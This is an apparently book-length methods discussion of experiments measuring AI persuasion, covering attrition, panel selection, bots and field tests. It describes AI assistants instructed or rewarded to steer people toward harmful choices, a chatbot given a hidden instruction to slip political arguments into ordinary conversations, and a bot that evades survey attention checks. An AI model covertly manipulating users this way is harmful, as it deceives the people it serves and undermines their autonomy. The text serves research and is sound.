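Sabour and colleagues tested whether AI assistants could steer people towards choices that would harm them. They recruited participants through Prolific and posters on WeChat, a Chinese social media app. Each person worked through three imaginary problems about either shopping or emotional difficulties, such as a conflict with a friend. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, talked with an assistant based on GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated the options again.

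A neutral assistant had instructions to help the user. A manipulative assistant earned 100 points for steering the user to one harmful option, 50 for either of the other harmful options, and none for the good one. A second manipulative assistant had the same goal and a list of psychological tactics.

For the shopping problems, participants switched to a harmful option in 61.4 percent of cases with the manipulative assistant, 59.6 percent with the manipulative assistant that also had tactics, and 28.3 percent with the neutral assistant. (The abstract gives different rates for the neutral and manipulative assistants, but the effect size in the paper fits the rates given here.) For the emotional problems, the rates were 42.3, 41.5 and 12.8 percent, in the same order. These rates include switches from one harmful option to another.

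The denominator is the number of decisions made by people who finished and followed the rules. Of the 326 people who registered, 72 left after the initial survey, 12 failed an attention check, and the researchers disqualified 19 for not following the guidelines. The researchers analysed 233 people, although subtracting those losses from 326 gives 223. They do not report the losses by arm or what the 19 did wrong.

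The researchers assigned participants to arms after the initial survey, so the 72 people may have left before or after assignment. This timing matters most because it determines how many participants the comparison lost. If they left before assignment, the comparison lost only about 12 percent of its participants. Assuming equal losses in each arm, the worst-case lower bound on the manipulative assistant's effect on shopping decisions would then be 17 points, compared with a recorded difference of 33 points. If they left after assignment, the arms lost about 29 percent of their participants and the bounds would include zero.

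The margins of error are also probably too small. The main test compared 699 decisions, three from each person, and apparently treated them as independent. Someone who trusts the assistant on one problem is likely to trust it on the next, so three decisions from one person provide less information than one decision each from three people.

### Everyone targeted or only those who engaged

The choice of denominator can reverse the result of a phishing trial, which tests how many people fall for a fraudulent message. In an invented example, researchers send an AI-written email to 1,000 people and a standard scam email to another 1,000. Because of its subject line, 600 people open the AI email, and 90 of them click the link. Only 300 open the standard email, and 60 click. The AI email has the higher click rate among everyone who was sent it (9% against 6%), but the lower rate among those who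 opened it (15% against 20%).

| | Sent | Opened | Clicked | Clicks per person targeted | Clicks per person who opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI email | 1,000 | 600 | 90 | 9% | 15% |
| Standard email | 1,000 | 300 | 60 | 6% | 20% |

The AI email is more dangerous because it catches more people, but it looks weaker if researchers count only those who opened it, which is another exclusion after random assignment. The AI's better subject line gets people to open the email who would have ignored the standard one, and they may be less likely to click. The percentage of all targeted people who clicked is an intention-to-treat estimate and avoids this problem.

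In a Turing test, people chat by text and guess whether their partner is a human or a machine. Attrition can bias the result, usually in the opposite direction. If 40 of 100 people would mistake a model for a human, its success rate is 40 percent. If 20 of the other 60 quickly spot the machine and leave without recording a guess, the rate rises to 50 percent. Researchers can avoid this by letting people guess as soon as they are sure. The quiz in which Claude argued for false answers as well as true ones, described earlier, similarly measured deception only among people who took part in a conversation.

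### How suspicion and consent remove wary people

A deception study can lose wary people at several stages. Suppose that 30 of every 100 people are too wary to be fooled, and that a deceptive assistant would fool 28 of the other 70. The rate for the whole group is 28 percent. If half of the wary people decline to join, the rate among participants is 28 out of 85, or 33 percent. If ten of the remaining wary people then notice something odd during the conversation and quit, the recorded rate is 28 out of 75, or 37 percent.

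Unlike people who decline to join, those who quit because they detect the deception bias the comparison between assistants, since a neutral assistant gives them nothing to detect. In the study by Sabour and colleagues, some people who finished mentioned a hidden motive without being asked about one. For the shopping problems, 13.2 percent did so after talking with the manipulative assistant, 28.9 percent when it also had tactics, and none after talking with the neutral one. These figures leave out anyone who was suspicious enough to quit.

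The entry rules also required experience with AI assistants, which excluded people who avoid them out of distrust. Losing these wary people makes manipulation look more effective. The researchers turned away people with a current physical or mental illness, to protect them from distress. *Recital 29* warns that AI systems may exploit people's vulnerabilities, including those due to disability, so this rule may have removed some of the people most at risk, which could make manipulation look less effective.

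Akbulut and colleagues also had to hide the purpose of their experiments. They told some participants that they were testing a new financial or health platform and others that real non-profit groups were involved. Participants could not leave the browser window, because a quick search would have shown that the groups didn't exist. Outside a study, a suspicious person could make that search before donating. If anyone was dropped from the study for leaving to check, the data would be missing one of the people least likely to fall for a real scam.

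## Who joins online panels

People who distrust AI can be missing from a study because they never signed up for the panel it recruits from. Whether a result from panel members holds for the public depends on who joins and how much people's reactions differ.

### The gap between panel and public

Suppose each member of the public has some chance of joining the study, called p, and a persuasive conversation would move that person by an amount called τ (the Greek letter tau). People with a high p make up more of the panel than of the public, so the average effect in the panel is the average of p × τ divided by the average of p. Subtracting the public's average effect gives:

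panel effect − population effect = Cov(τ, p) ÷ average p

Cov is the covariance, the average of p × τ minus the product of the averages of p and τ. It is positive if people who are more likely to join also move more, negative if they move less, and zero if joining and moving are unrelated.

In an invented example, half the public trusts AI and would move 12 points, while the other half does not and would move 4, so the average effect in the population is 8 points. If 3 percent of the trusting half and 1 percent of the other half join a panel, 75 percent of its members trust AI, and the average effect in the experiment is 10 points. In the formula, the average of p × τ is 0.20 and the product of the averages is 0.02 × 8, or 0.16. The covariance is the difference, 0.04, and dividing it by 0.02 gives the 2-point gap between the panel and the population. Joining rates of 30 and 10 percent would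 give the same gap, because only the ratio between the rates matters.

Researchers often weight a panel so that its mix of ages, sexes and parties matches the public's. If people who trust AI make up 75 percent of every group in the panel, the weights leave the estimate at 10 points. Even if trust varies with age, the weights may help very little. Suppose 60 percent of the younger half of the public and 40 percent of the older half trust AI, and people of any age who trust it are three times as likely to join as those who don't. They then make up 82 percent of the younger panel members and 67 percent of the older ones. Weighting the two age groups equally lowers the estimate from 10 points to 9.9.

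Weighting by trust itself, with each trusting member counted as two thirds of a person and each distrusting member as two people, would bring the estimate back to 8. It would also increase the margin of error, so that a weighted study of 1,000 people would be about as precise as an unweighted study of 750. Researchers would need to know how common trust in AI is among the public. As with dropout, the correction also depends on the missing people reacting like the members who share their level of trust.

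### Where participants come from

Most of the experiments described so far recruited through Prolific or CloudResearch Connect, which keep their own lists of members. Lucid is a marketplace that supplies respondents from many other panels. Voter files are official lists of registered voters, and in some American states they include email addresses. For the field experiment in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) used such files from California, Florida and South Dakota to recruit people.

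| Group | Age | Politics | AI use or trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific members in the US, UK and Canada, 2026 | 17% aged 55 or over | Not asked | 63% use ChatGPT at least weekly |
| Connect members entering the first study in *Just the Facts* | Average 36 | 46% Democrat, 19% Republican | Trust averages 4.1 on a 1–7 scale |
| Voter-file recruits who took the final survey | Average 48 | 51% Democrat, 17% Republican | Use averages 3.4 on a 1–5 scale |
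| All registered voters in the same three states | Average 51 | 39% Democrat, 31% Republican | Not on the voter file |

The Prolific figures come from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 2,500 members without selecting them for AI use. Among the 500 who answered a later survey, 32 percent used ChatGPT every day. AI use was also heavy in *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), an experiment on resisting AI persuasion, where 38 percent of participants used AI several times a day and fewer than 1 percent never used it.

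Frequent use doesn't necessarily mean high trust. These members were close to neutral on average, since 4 on the Connect trust scale means "neither agree nor disagree" that new AI technologies are trustworthy. The hypothetical panel, in which 75 percent of members trust AI, may exaggerate the problem, but finding out by how much would require asking a random sample of the public the same question.

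Connect members are also well educated. In the first study of *Just the Facts*, 58 percent of those who gave their details had a bachelor's degree. A study's topic then affects which of them are included. Costello and colleagues needed people who believed a conspiracy theory. The people they kept were more likely to be Republican than those who named no such belief (23 percent versus 14) and less likely to be graduates (55 percent versus 61). Trust in AI was about the same in both groups.

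Who joins a study can depend on the time of day it opens. Sehgal and colleagues opened a survey on Prolific during the British morning, and 71 percent of their respondents were British. British people make up only about a third of Prolific's active members in the three countries surveyed. Members with fewer than 100 approved submissions were also underrepresented.

Some panel members have taken a large number of studies. Sehgal and colleagues examined the records of 408 Prolific members, selected because they used ChatGPT regularly and had some experience on Prolific. These members averaged roughly 1,750 study records each over about three years. Someone with that much practice may guess the purpose of a study that involves a chat about tax policy.

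The election-fraud experiments recruited respondents through Lucid. Lucid's respondents are harder to describe because they come from many suppliers and recent figures on their AI use are hard to find.

The voter-file recruits are not a random sample of the public either. Only about one in 700 of the people invited started the first survey. Those who reached the last survey were more Democratic than registered voters overall and more likely to have voted in 2024 (84 percent versus 72 percent). They had also agreed to use a chatbot for about three months, and people who dislike AI are probably even less willing to do that than to join a panel.

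### Traits that change the effect

An unrepresentative panel misestimates the average persuasive effect only if its members differ from the population in traits that change how much people are persuaded. Costello and colleagues tested many traits that might do this, and the table shows how much each one changed the effect of a debunking conversation, in points on a 0–100 scale. For comparison, the effect was about 14 points at an average level of trust in AI.

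| Trait | Change in the effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI, per step on a seven-point scale | +2.1 | 1.3 to 3.0 |
| Open-minded thinking, per standard deviation | +3.7 | 1.0 to 6.5 |
| Finding earlier counterarguments weak, per standard deviation | −3.5 | −6.4 to −0.6 |
| Education, per standard deviation | −2.6 | −5.3 to 0.1 |
| Religiosity, per standard deviation | −0.9 | −3.9 to 2.0 |
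| Age, per standard deviation | −0.4 | −3.3 to 2.5 |
| Republican instead of Democrat | −4.5 | −10.2 to 1.2 |

The result for trust is the most reliable, because it is based on 2,594 people from three experiments. Participants completed the questionnaire on open-minded thinking about 12 days after the conversation, so people who had changed their minds may have described themselves as more open-minded. Women moved 8.3 points further than men in one study, but there was no such difference in three other experiments.

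Age, religiosity, education and party had no statistically significant influence, but these tests used only about 540 people. The confidence interval for party includes an effect 10 points smaller for Republicans. In a separate experiment on economic misconceptions, *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) found that ChatGPT persuaded supporters of both parties.

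If education does reduce the effect, a panel with many graduates would understate it, while a panel with many people who trust AI would overstate it. The two errors could partly cancel. *When AI Persuades* (2026) gives some reason to think age and education matter. Its participants saw AI explanations, some deliberately misleading, and older people and those with graduate degrees lost more trust when the explanations were misleading. The experiment measured trust in the AI, not political opinions, so it doesn't contradict the table.

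The trust result gives a rough idea of the possible error. If the public's average trust were a full step below the panel's, the panel would overstate a 14-point effect by about 2 points. People one standard deviation below average in trust still moved 10.7 points, so a moderate difference in trust could not make a large effect negligible.

This calculation assumes that trust itself makes people easier to persuade, but trusting people may just be more agreeable in general. Experiments that change what people think of the model provide better evidence, and they show that these views do affect how far people change their opinions. The warning about AI persuasion that Orchinik and Rand tested cut opinion change by about half. DiGiuseppe and Robison told some participants that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources from the opposing party. The strongest version of this message reduced persuasion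 by 28 percent, and participants who saw it wrote more and argued back more.

General questions about trust may not capture these views well. Orchinik and Rand's warning did not significantly lower general trust in AI. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) reports a similar mismatch. People who knew more about AI rated its competence lower, but the experiment found no link between their knowledge and how much their opinions shifted. Frequent users trusted AI more, so a panel full of them probably trusts AI more than the public does.

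Nationality may matter as well, but the country comparisons in Google DeepMind's manipulation experiments did not isolate AI's effect.

### Why panel results often carry over

Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018), in *Generalizability of heterogeneous treatment effect estimates across samples*, give the best evidence that unrepresentative panels can produce the right answer. They reanalysed 27 survey experiments run first on a nationally representative sample of Americans and then on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The data included 101,745 responses.

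Earlier work had shown that the average effects in the two samples were usually close, which means the covariance in the formula was near zero. This could happen because everyone reacts in much the same way, or because people's reactions differ but are unrelated to whether they join. To find out which, Coppock and colleagues estimated each effect separately for 16 groups defined by age, education, gender, race, ideology and party.

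A group's estimated effect differed significantly between the two samples in 59 of 393 comparisons, or 15 percent. Chance alone would produce about 5 percent, so some of the differences were probably real. But the two samples never showed significant effects in opposite directions. Within most experiments, effects were similar across groups, and the groups that moved furthest in one sample were usually not those that moved furthest in the other. Coppock and colleagues concluded that the results carried over mainly because effects varied little from person to person.

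If the effects of AI persuasion also vary little with people's traits, it hardly matters who joins a panel. The mostly weak results for age, religiosity and party in *Just the Facts* fit this. But Coppock and colleagues ran their 27 experiments before chatbots of this kind existed, and the six traits they measured did not include trust in AI. They argue that if effects vary so little with the traits they could measure, large variation with unmeasured ones is unlikely. In AI persuasion, however, researchers have found that one of the traits missing from those six does change the effect.

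Everyone in a survey experiment can read the same paragraph, but in a chat the model responds to what each participant writes, so someone who types one-word answers gets a different treatment from someone who asks for evidence. Willingness to chat may therefore affect both who joins a study and how much their views change, which would create a covariance between participation and persuasion.

Researchers rarely measure willingness to chat, and they can't easily ask people who decline an invitation about it. They could learn something about it by randomly varying the payment. If people who join only for a higher fee change their views less than those who would join for a low one, the effect on people who never join is probably smaller still. Coppock and colleagues also held the treatment and the setting constant, so their results don't show whether a conversation in a paid study resembles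 one at home.

### Screening and repeat participants

Researchers remove some of the people who sign up. In their first study, Orchinik and Rand recruited 2,361 Connect members, and 312 of them (13 percent) failed attention and bot checks. Another 36 left before random assignment and 21 after it. The checks therefore removed about 15 times as many people as left after assignment. In the second study, 144 of 1,555 recruits failed the checks.

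These checks came before assignment, so they affect only which people the estimate describes. If the 13 percent who failed were all real people whom no conversation would have persuaded, an effect of 10 points among the rest would be 8.7 points among everyone recruited. Removing any who were bots makes the sample more like the public.

Who counts as inattentive depends on the question used to check attention. In the first study in *Just the Facts*, about a fifth of the final sample failed a trick question about news websites, but Costello and colleagues did not exclude anyone for failing it. Researchers also exclude people for technical reasons. In the second study, the team excluded 483 of 2,082 recruits for opening the survey on a phone, where the chat did not display reliably.

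Some people enter the same study more than once. When Costello and colleagues combined two waves of recruitment for their first study, they removed 75 duplicate records. The data still included second submissions from another 75 people because an earlier check had excluded their first ones. Most of these people had already talked with the AI. Leaving them out changed the differences between conditions by at most 0.78 points, and the largest difference grew from 7.2 to 7.9 points.

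That is reassuring about people who entered one study twice, but it provides little evidence about the effect of having taken hundreds of other studies. Researchers would have to compare experienced panel members with newcomers in the same experiment to test that effect.

### Bots and AI-written answers

A panel member might also be a computer program. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an automated respondent that used OpenAI's o4-mini model to complete surveys. The respondent had an invented age, education and income, kept a record of its earlier answers, and made plausible typing mistakes. It passed 99.8 percent of 6,000 standard attention checks. On a question with instructions for humans to type 17 and for language models to type the first digits of pi, it typed 17 every time.

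Westwood also found that the program could guess a researcher's hypothesis and give answers that confirmed it. In a persuasion experiment, bots that guessed the purpose of the conversation could make the effect look too large, while bots that never changed their answers would make it look too small.

Bots distort the recorded effect more when they are more common. Suppose a conversation moves real people by 10 points. With bots making up 1 percent of each arm, the recorded effect is 9.9 points if the bots' answers never change and 10.2 if they shift 30 points in the direction the researcher seems to want. With bots at 16 percent, it is 8.4 points in the first case and 13.2 in the second.

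Those two percentages match recent measurements. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a 2026 study led by Andrew Gordon, a researcher at Prolific. The study flagged fewer than 1 percent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies as probably not human, compared with about 16 percent of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk. Gordon thinks the flagged answers came from old-fashioned scripted bots, because they were poor, while real chatbots did better than people on most of the survey's quality measures.

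Prolific paid for the study and made the detection tool. In tests, the tool caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. But outside researchers can't check it, as Westwood pointed out to Retraction Watch.

In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that completing a survey from a link is much easier than staying in a panel undetected. Companies such as Prolific and CloudResearch track each member's devices and behaviour across studies, and Westwood did not test whether an automated respondent could evade that tracking. Gordon is a co-author, and Rothschild used to advise Prolific. The objection is still fair, because Westwood showed what a bot could do but did not measure how many bots there are.

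Some survey respondents who look like bots are people. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes an industry of people in other countries who take surveys for money, some of whom know little English.

A more common problem is real participants who ask a chatbot for help. Sehgal and colleagues compared the 408 members' ChatGPT histories with their Prolific records. About 68 percent had used ChatGPT on at least one study, but they had used it for only 1 percent of their 712,930 submissions. Twenty-one people accounted for 64 percent of the assisted submissions. The true rate could be higher, because three quarters of the members also used other chatbots, whose histories the researchers did not have.

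Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, found much more AI-written text in a series of surveys with 250 respondents, from under 10 percent on Prolific to over 80 percent on Mechanical Turk. They tested particular surveys, while Sehgal and colleagues averaged over everything members did, including many quick multiple-choice tasks.

Persuasion experiments may have rates of AI use above 1 percent because they take time and require writing. Sehgal and colleagues found more AI help in longer and better-paid studies. If a participant pastes the model's arguments into ChatGPT and sends back its replies, the conversation is mostly between two models. The participant may read little, and the recorded effect will be too small. Participants in the Sehgal study also asked for help with opinions and personal questions, and about half of the assisted submissions included a choice, a rating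 or another short fixed answer. Checks for AI-written paragraphs alone would miss these answers.

Panels do little to discourage AI use. Members were paid for 99.6 percent of AI-assisted submissions, including all 60 where the instructions clearly banned AI and the researchers had decided whether to pay.

### Basic income in two samples

Velez and colleagues offer a rare comparison of persuasion on the same issue in two samples. Before their field experiment, they tested persuasive chats about a universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) on 1,000 Prolific members. At the end of the experiment, they gave a similar chat to some of the people they had recruited from voter files. In both samples, the model argued against the participant's view, and the control group talked about something else.

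| | Prolific members | Voter-file recruits |
|---|---|---|
| Effect, in standard deviations | 0.56 with DeepSeek V3.2; 0.82 with Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.36 |
| Where they lived | Not limited to three states | California, Florida and South Dakota |
| Earlier use of the researchers' chatbot | None | About 12 weeks |
| Earlier questions about basic income | None in previous weeks | About a dozen |

The Prolific effects were 1.6 and 2.3 times as large. Given the margins of error, the gap with DeepSeek could be anywhere from about 0 to 0.4 standard deviations, but the gap with Claude is unlikely to be due to chance.

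Differences between the participants are one possible cause. Among the voter-file recruits, the chat moved supporters of a basic income by 0.42 standard deviations and opponents by 0.22, so a sample with more supporters would show a larger effect. But even a sample of only supporters would reach just 0.42. Prolific members may also trust AI more, although the voter-file recruits had chosen to spend months with a chatbot and were hardly sceptical.

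The other differences could matter as much. After stating an opinion on basic income week after week, people may be less willing to change it. The recruits also knew from the consent form that they might see persuasive material, and a chatbot's arguments may have impressed them less after they had talked with it for months. The choice of model matters too. On Prolific, the two models' effects differed by 0.26 standard deviations, more than the 0.20 gap between DeepSeek's result and the voter-file result.

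Two technical differences are less likely to explain the gap. The voter-file estimate adjusts for people's earlier answers, which should mainly make it more precise. A narrower spread of opinion on Prolific would inflate the standardised effects there, but the spread would have to be about a third smaller to turn 0.36 into 0.56.

The comparison therefore shows that a Prolific result can be well above another group's, but it doesn't show that panel membership is the reason. A better test would give both groups the same chat with the same model in the same week and ask everyone beforehand how much they trust AI.

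## Whether people have the conversation outside a study

Even if a study's participants matched the public perfectly, its results could mislead researchers about how much chatbots change public opinion, because the participants were all paid to have the conversation. Few people start a political conversation with a chatbot on their own, and those who do may be easier or harder to persuade than everyone else.

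### Receiving and accepting a message

In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), the political scientist John Zaller described persuasion as two steps. A person first has to receive a message, by coming across it and taking it in, and then has to accept it. People who follow politics closely receive the most messages, but they also know the most counterarguments. People who ignore politics hear little, though they might accept more of what they heard. Zaller therefore expected many messages to change opinions most among people who pay moderate attention to politics.

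Let r be the chance that someone has a persuasive conversation and τ the number of points it would move them. If people who don't have the conversation don't move, then:

average effect on the public = average of r × τ = (average r × average τ) + Cov(r, τ)

Nearly everyone in a survey experiment has the conversation, so r, the probability of having it, is close to 1 and the experiment measures the average of τ, the conversation's effect on a person. Suppose that average is 10 points across the public, and 5 percent of people would have the conversation outside a study. Multiplying the two gives an effect on the public of 0.5 points. But if those 5 percent are political enthusiasts who would move only 4 points, the true effect is 0.2 points. In this example the covariance between r and τ is negative. It could instead be positive, for example if people consult a chatbot mainly about elections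 in which they have no preference yet.

### The cost of persuading one voter

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimated both steps in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* and combined the estimates into a cost per persuaded voter. They ran two experiments on Prolific for the acceptance step.

In the first experiment, in December 2024, about 5,200 people watched an unrelated video, watched a teacher argue for three minutes that illegal immigrants should qualify for in-state college tuition, or discussed the policy with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On a five-point scale of support for such policies, Claude moved people 0.36 points and the teacher 0.35. Five weeks later, the effects were 0.21 and 0.20. The second experiment, in March 2025, compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds on three issues. The advertisements were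 more persuasive by 0.06 points.

No chatbot arm lost more than 2.9 percent of its participants during the session. But 32 percent of the placebo group and 35 to 36 percent of the other groups were missing from the five-week survey, which the cost estimates depend on.

For the advertisement, the researchers started from a lasting effect of about 5 percentage points. They asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of a video's effect in a survey experiment would remain if it ran as an unskippable YouTube advertisement. The answers ranged from 1 to 60 percent, with a median of 14. The researchers used the lowest, 1 percent, which reduced the effect to 0.05 points. At $50 per thousand viewings, each viewing costs 5 cents, so persuading one voter costs $100 (5 cents divided by 0.0005).

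The researchers advertised a conversation on platforms owned by Meta, the parent company of Facebook and Instagram, to find out how much it costs to get someone to have one. One campaign offered nothing in return, and another offered $1.

| Recruitment | People who saw the offer | Wrote to the chatbot at least once | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, unpaid | 14,523 | 55 (0.4%) | $3.68 | $74 |
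| Meta, $1 reward | 8,253 | 102 (1.2%) | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific | Not applicable | Not applicable | $2.39 | $48 |

Even the reward mostly bought silence. In 59 percent of the conversations it produced, the person wrote nothing and saw only the chatbot's greeting.

The chatbot looks cheaper than the advertisement largely because Chen and colleagues assumed that the advertisement would lose 99 percent of its effect outside the experiment and that the chatbot would lose none. With the experts' median answer, the advertisement would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than any of the chatbot estimates. Even against the $100 figure, the chatbot is cheaper only if a real conversation keeps at least half to three quarters of its experimental effect, depending on how people are recruited. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's effect, since Prolific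 members engaged with it more than people who came from Meta.

The response rates are more informative than the dollar figures. If 0.4 percent of the people who see an offer have the conversation and it moves them 5 points, the average effect on everyone who sees the offer is 0.02 points. Prolific has about 110,000 active members in the United States, so a campaign that talked with all of them would gain about 5,500 votes. The researchers concluded that traditional advertising is much easier to scale up. The journal version reaches the same conclusion, according to the summary in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026). *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) also argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening.

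### An assistant with a hidden instruction

A company that runs a popular chatbot doesn't need to advertise, because its users are already talking with the chatbot. It could tell the model to slip political arguments into ordinary conversations. Velez and colleagues tested this in a field experiment. They built an assistant with web search, voice and file uploads, and recruited registered voters to use it in the summer of 2026.

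Participants used the assistant for four weeks before the researchers assigned them to one of three arms. For the next eight weeks, 1,422 people had an assistant with a hidden instruction to argue against their own view of a universal basic income. Another 1,106 kept the unmodified assistant. The remaining 632 also kept it, but in the final survey they had one openly persuasive chat about basic income, while everyone else chatted about autumn.

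The hidden instruction was mild. When a conversation touched on jobs, money, taxes or similar subjects, the assistant could add one or two sentences for or against a basic income, but only once. A second model checked each addition, and the software deleted closing paragraphs that looked forced.

The table shows how the group changed between the voter file and the final survey.

| Stage | People | Democrat | Republican | Voted in 2022 | White (Florida only) | Black (Florida only) |
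|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All registered voters in the three states | About 37 million | 39% | 31% | 48% | 62% | 12% |
| Invited by email | 4.97 million | 43% | 26% | 46% | 61% | 11% |
| Started the first survey | 7,099 | 49% | 18% | 55% | 65% | 8% |
| Randomly assigned | 3,160 | 52% | 16% | 61% | 71% | 6% |
| Took the final survey | 2,566 | 51% | 17% | 63% | 72% | 6% |

Nearly all of the change happened before random assignment, when people ignored the invitation or stopped using the assistant in the first month, so it does not bias the comparison between arms.

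After assignment, each arm lost 19 percent of its participants. The rates differed by less than half a percentage point, and a test of 20 traits measured earlier found no sign that different kinds of people had left different arms (p = 0.56).

Those losses can't bias the estimate for the open chat. People in that arm and the control arm had used the same assistant until the final survey, so only chance could have made them leave at different rates. Of the 1,412 people in those arms who began the survey, only six gave no opinion after the chat. The estimate for the hidden instruction is less secure, because people left while the instruction was in effect. Worst-case bounds would be about 1.5 points wide on the five-point scale, and the effect was 0.05 points. But the assistants were so similar that probably few people quit one who would have stayed with the other.

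### The effect of eight weeks

The hidden instruction moved opinion towards the assistant's side by 0.034 standard deviations (95 percent interval 0 to 0.069), and the single open chat moved it by 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41). Velez and colleagues also treated support for a basic income of $1,500 a month as a vote in an imaginary referendum. The open chat shifted that vote by 21 percentage points and the hidden instruction shifted it by 1 point (−1.6 to 3.7).

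Many participants never came across the argument. After five weeks, the persuasive assistant had mentioned a basic income to only a third of the participants given it. The researchers then added an economics story to the daily news page and suggested economic topics on the home screen, in all three arms. By the end, the share had reached 60 percent. At the earlier pace, reaching that share would have taken 11 more weeks.

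The assistant mentioned a basic income in about 3.4 percent of conversations, and each participant had about 65 conversations. The mentions were concentrated among some participants. If they had been spread at random, almost 90 percent of participants would have seen at least one. The average rate per conversation is therefore a poor measure of how many people a message reaches.

The assistant sometimes hedged, so a mention wasn't always an argument. Among people who took the final survey, the hidden instruction raised the share who had heard the assistant argue its assigned side by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives a complier average causal effect (CACE) of 0.068 standard deviations, which is the estimated effect on people who heard the argument because of the instruction.

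### Why the gap was tenfold

If missed exposure were the only reason for the gap, the hidden instruction should have had 51 percent of the open chat's effect, or about 0.18 standard deviations (0.36 × 0.51). The actual effect was 0.034, so missed exposure explains a halving of the effect but not the remaining difference, which is about fivefold.

Weaker messages probably explain part of it. In a typical conversation where the assistant raised a basic income, the sentences that named it totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open chat. People who saw the assistant argue its side saw this in about 2.7 conversations on average, so they read perhaps 150 words on the subject in eight weeks, not far below 212. It may have mattered more that the argument was scattered through conversations about other things, since a person asking for help with a budget has little reason to stop and think about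 welfare policy.

An earlier test on the same platform suggests that hiding the aim does not in itself make persuasion weak. In July, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. They secretly instructed it to argue to half of the participants that social media is good for mental health, while the rest got a balanced account. The secret instruction moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, about half the effect of the open chat about basic income, although the issue was different and the assistant could make its full case.

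Fading is another likely cause. The researchers measured the effect of the open chat within minutes, while participants with the hidden instruction might have read the last argument weeks before the final survey. In the social media test, the effect fell from 0.17 to 0.10 after three weeks and to 0.03 after nine, when it was no longer statistically significant. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks after the open chat but cancelled it because the hidden instruction had so little effect, so nobody knows how much of the 0.36 lasted. If 40 percent did, roughly the share that lasted a month in the British experiments of 2025, the effect would have been 0.14, only about twice the CACE.

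The researchers looked for fading in people whose conversations had offered an opening for the argument in the 24 hours before the final survey. In this group the effect of the hidden instruction was 0.099, and the CACE was 0.14. For openings in the previous week, the effect was 0.059. This is only weak evidence of fading, because many of these people had probably not read the argument the day before. By a similar measure, the assistant used the opening in only 11 percent of the conversations that offered one. The effect may have been larger in the 24-hour group because those people were heavier users.

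The open chat may also have led some participants to say what they thought the researchers wanted. Participants rated it 1.55 standard deviations higher than the chat about autumn on whether it was trying to persuade them. The difference between the assistant with the hidden instruction and the ordinary assistant was 0.13 standard deviations. Answers given to please the researchers would therefore inflate the open chat's effect much more than the hidden instruction's, but the experiment did not measure how common such answers were.

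The researchers used earlier conversations to predict how often each person would give the assistant an opening to persuade them. The top third went on to have an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations each, compared with 0.78 in the bottom third, but the effect on them was no larger. The test was unlikely to detect a benefit from repetition even if there was one. If every conversation had added an equal amount, the two groups would have differed by only about 0.03 standard deviations, which is well within the margin of error.

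### What a more determined company could do

The results are for one restrained instruction on one issue. A company could have its assistant raise a subject more often or argue at greater length, or could train the model to be persuasive instead of just instructing it. It could also favour one party across many issues, so that almost any political question gave the assistant a chance to persuade. Effects were larger among the heaviest users of the assistant, and people who trusted it moved 0.060 standard deviations, compared with 0.021 for the rest. Most differences between such groups, including the one for trust (p = 0.38), could easily be due to chance. Still, months or years with a familiar assistant might have a larger effect than twelve weeks did.

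Other features of the experiment made persuasion easier than usual. Participants earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, and the added news story and suggested topics steered them towards economics. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and it comes up naturally in talk about work and money. During the experiment, 1.8 percent of conversations concerned economic problems, 0.3 percent immigration and 0.04 percent abortion. The researchers expect smaller effects on more divisive issues.

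Pushing harder could also drive users away. Even with the mild instruction, participants found the assistant slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it, by 0.11 standard deviations on each measure. They didn't send noticeably fewer messages, but they were paid to stay. Outside a study, people who disliked the assistant could switch to another one, and the company would lose the users who were hardest to persuade.

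The experiment shows that hidden persuasion was much weaker than an open conversation, but not that it was harmless. The interval for the estimated shift of 1 percentage point includes both no effect and a shift of more than 3 points, and even a 1-point shift could decide a close election.

### Experiments that let people choose

A survey experiment could measure part of the receiving step by letting some participants decline the conversation. In 2011, Brian Gaines and James Kuklinski proposed such a design, with the usual treatment and control arms plus a third arm where people choose between the treatment and the control activity.

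People who would choose the control chat do the same thing in the choice arm as in the control arm. Any difference between those two arms must therefore come from people who choose the persuasive conversation. Likewise, any difference between the persuasion arm and the choice arm must come from people who would have avoided it. This gives two formulas:

effect on choosers = (choice arm average − control average) ÷ share who choose persuasion

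effect on avoiders = (persuasion arm average − choice arm average) ÷ share who avoid it

In an invented example, the average final opinion is 50 in the control arm, 60 in the persuasion arm and 51 in the choice arm, where 20 percent of people choose the persuasive conversation. The effect on people who choose it is (51 − 50) ÷ 0.2, or 5 points, and the effect on people who avoid it is (60 − 51) ÷ 0.8, or 11.25 points. An ordinary experiment would measure an effect of 10 points, but the conversation shifts average opinion by only 1 point when people are free to avoid it.

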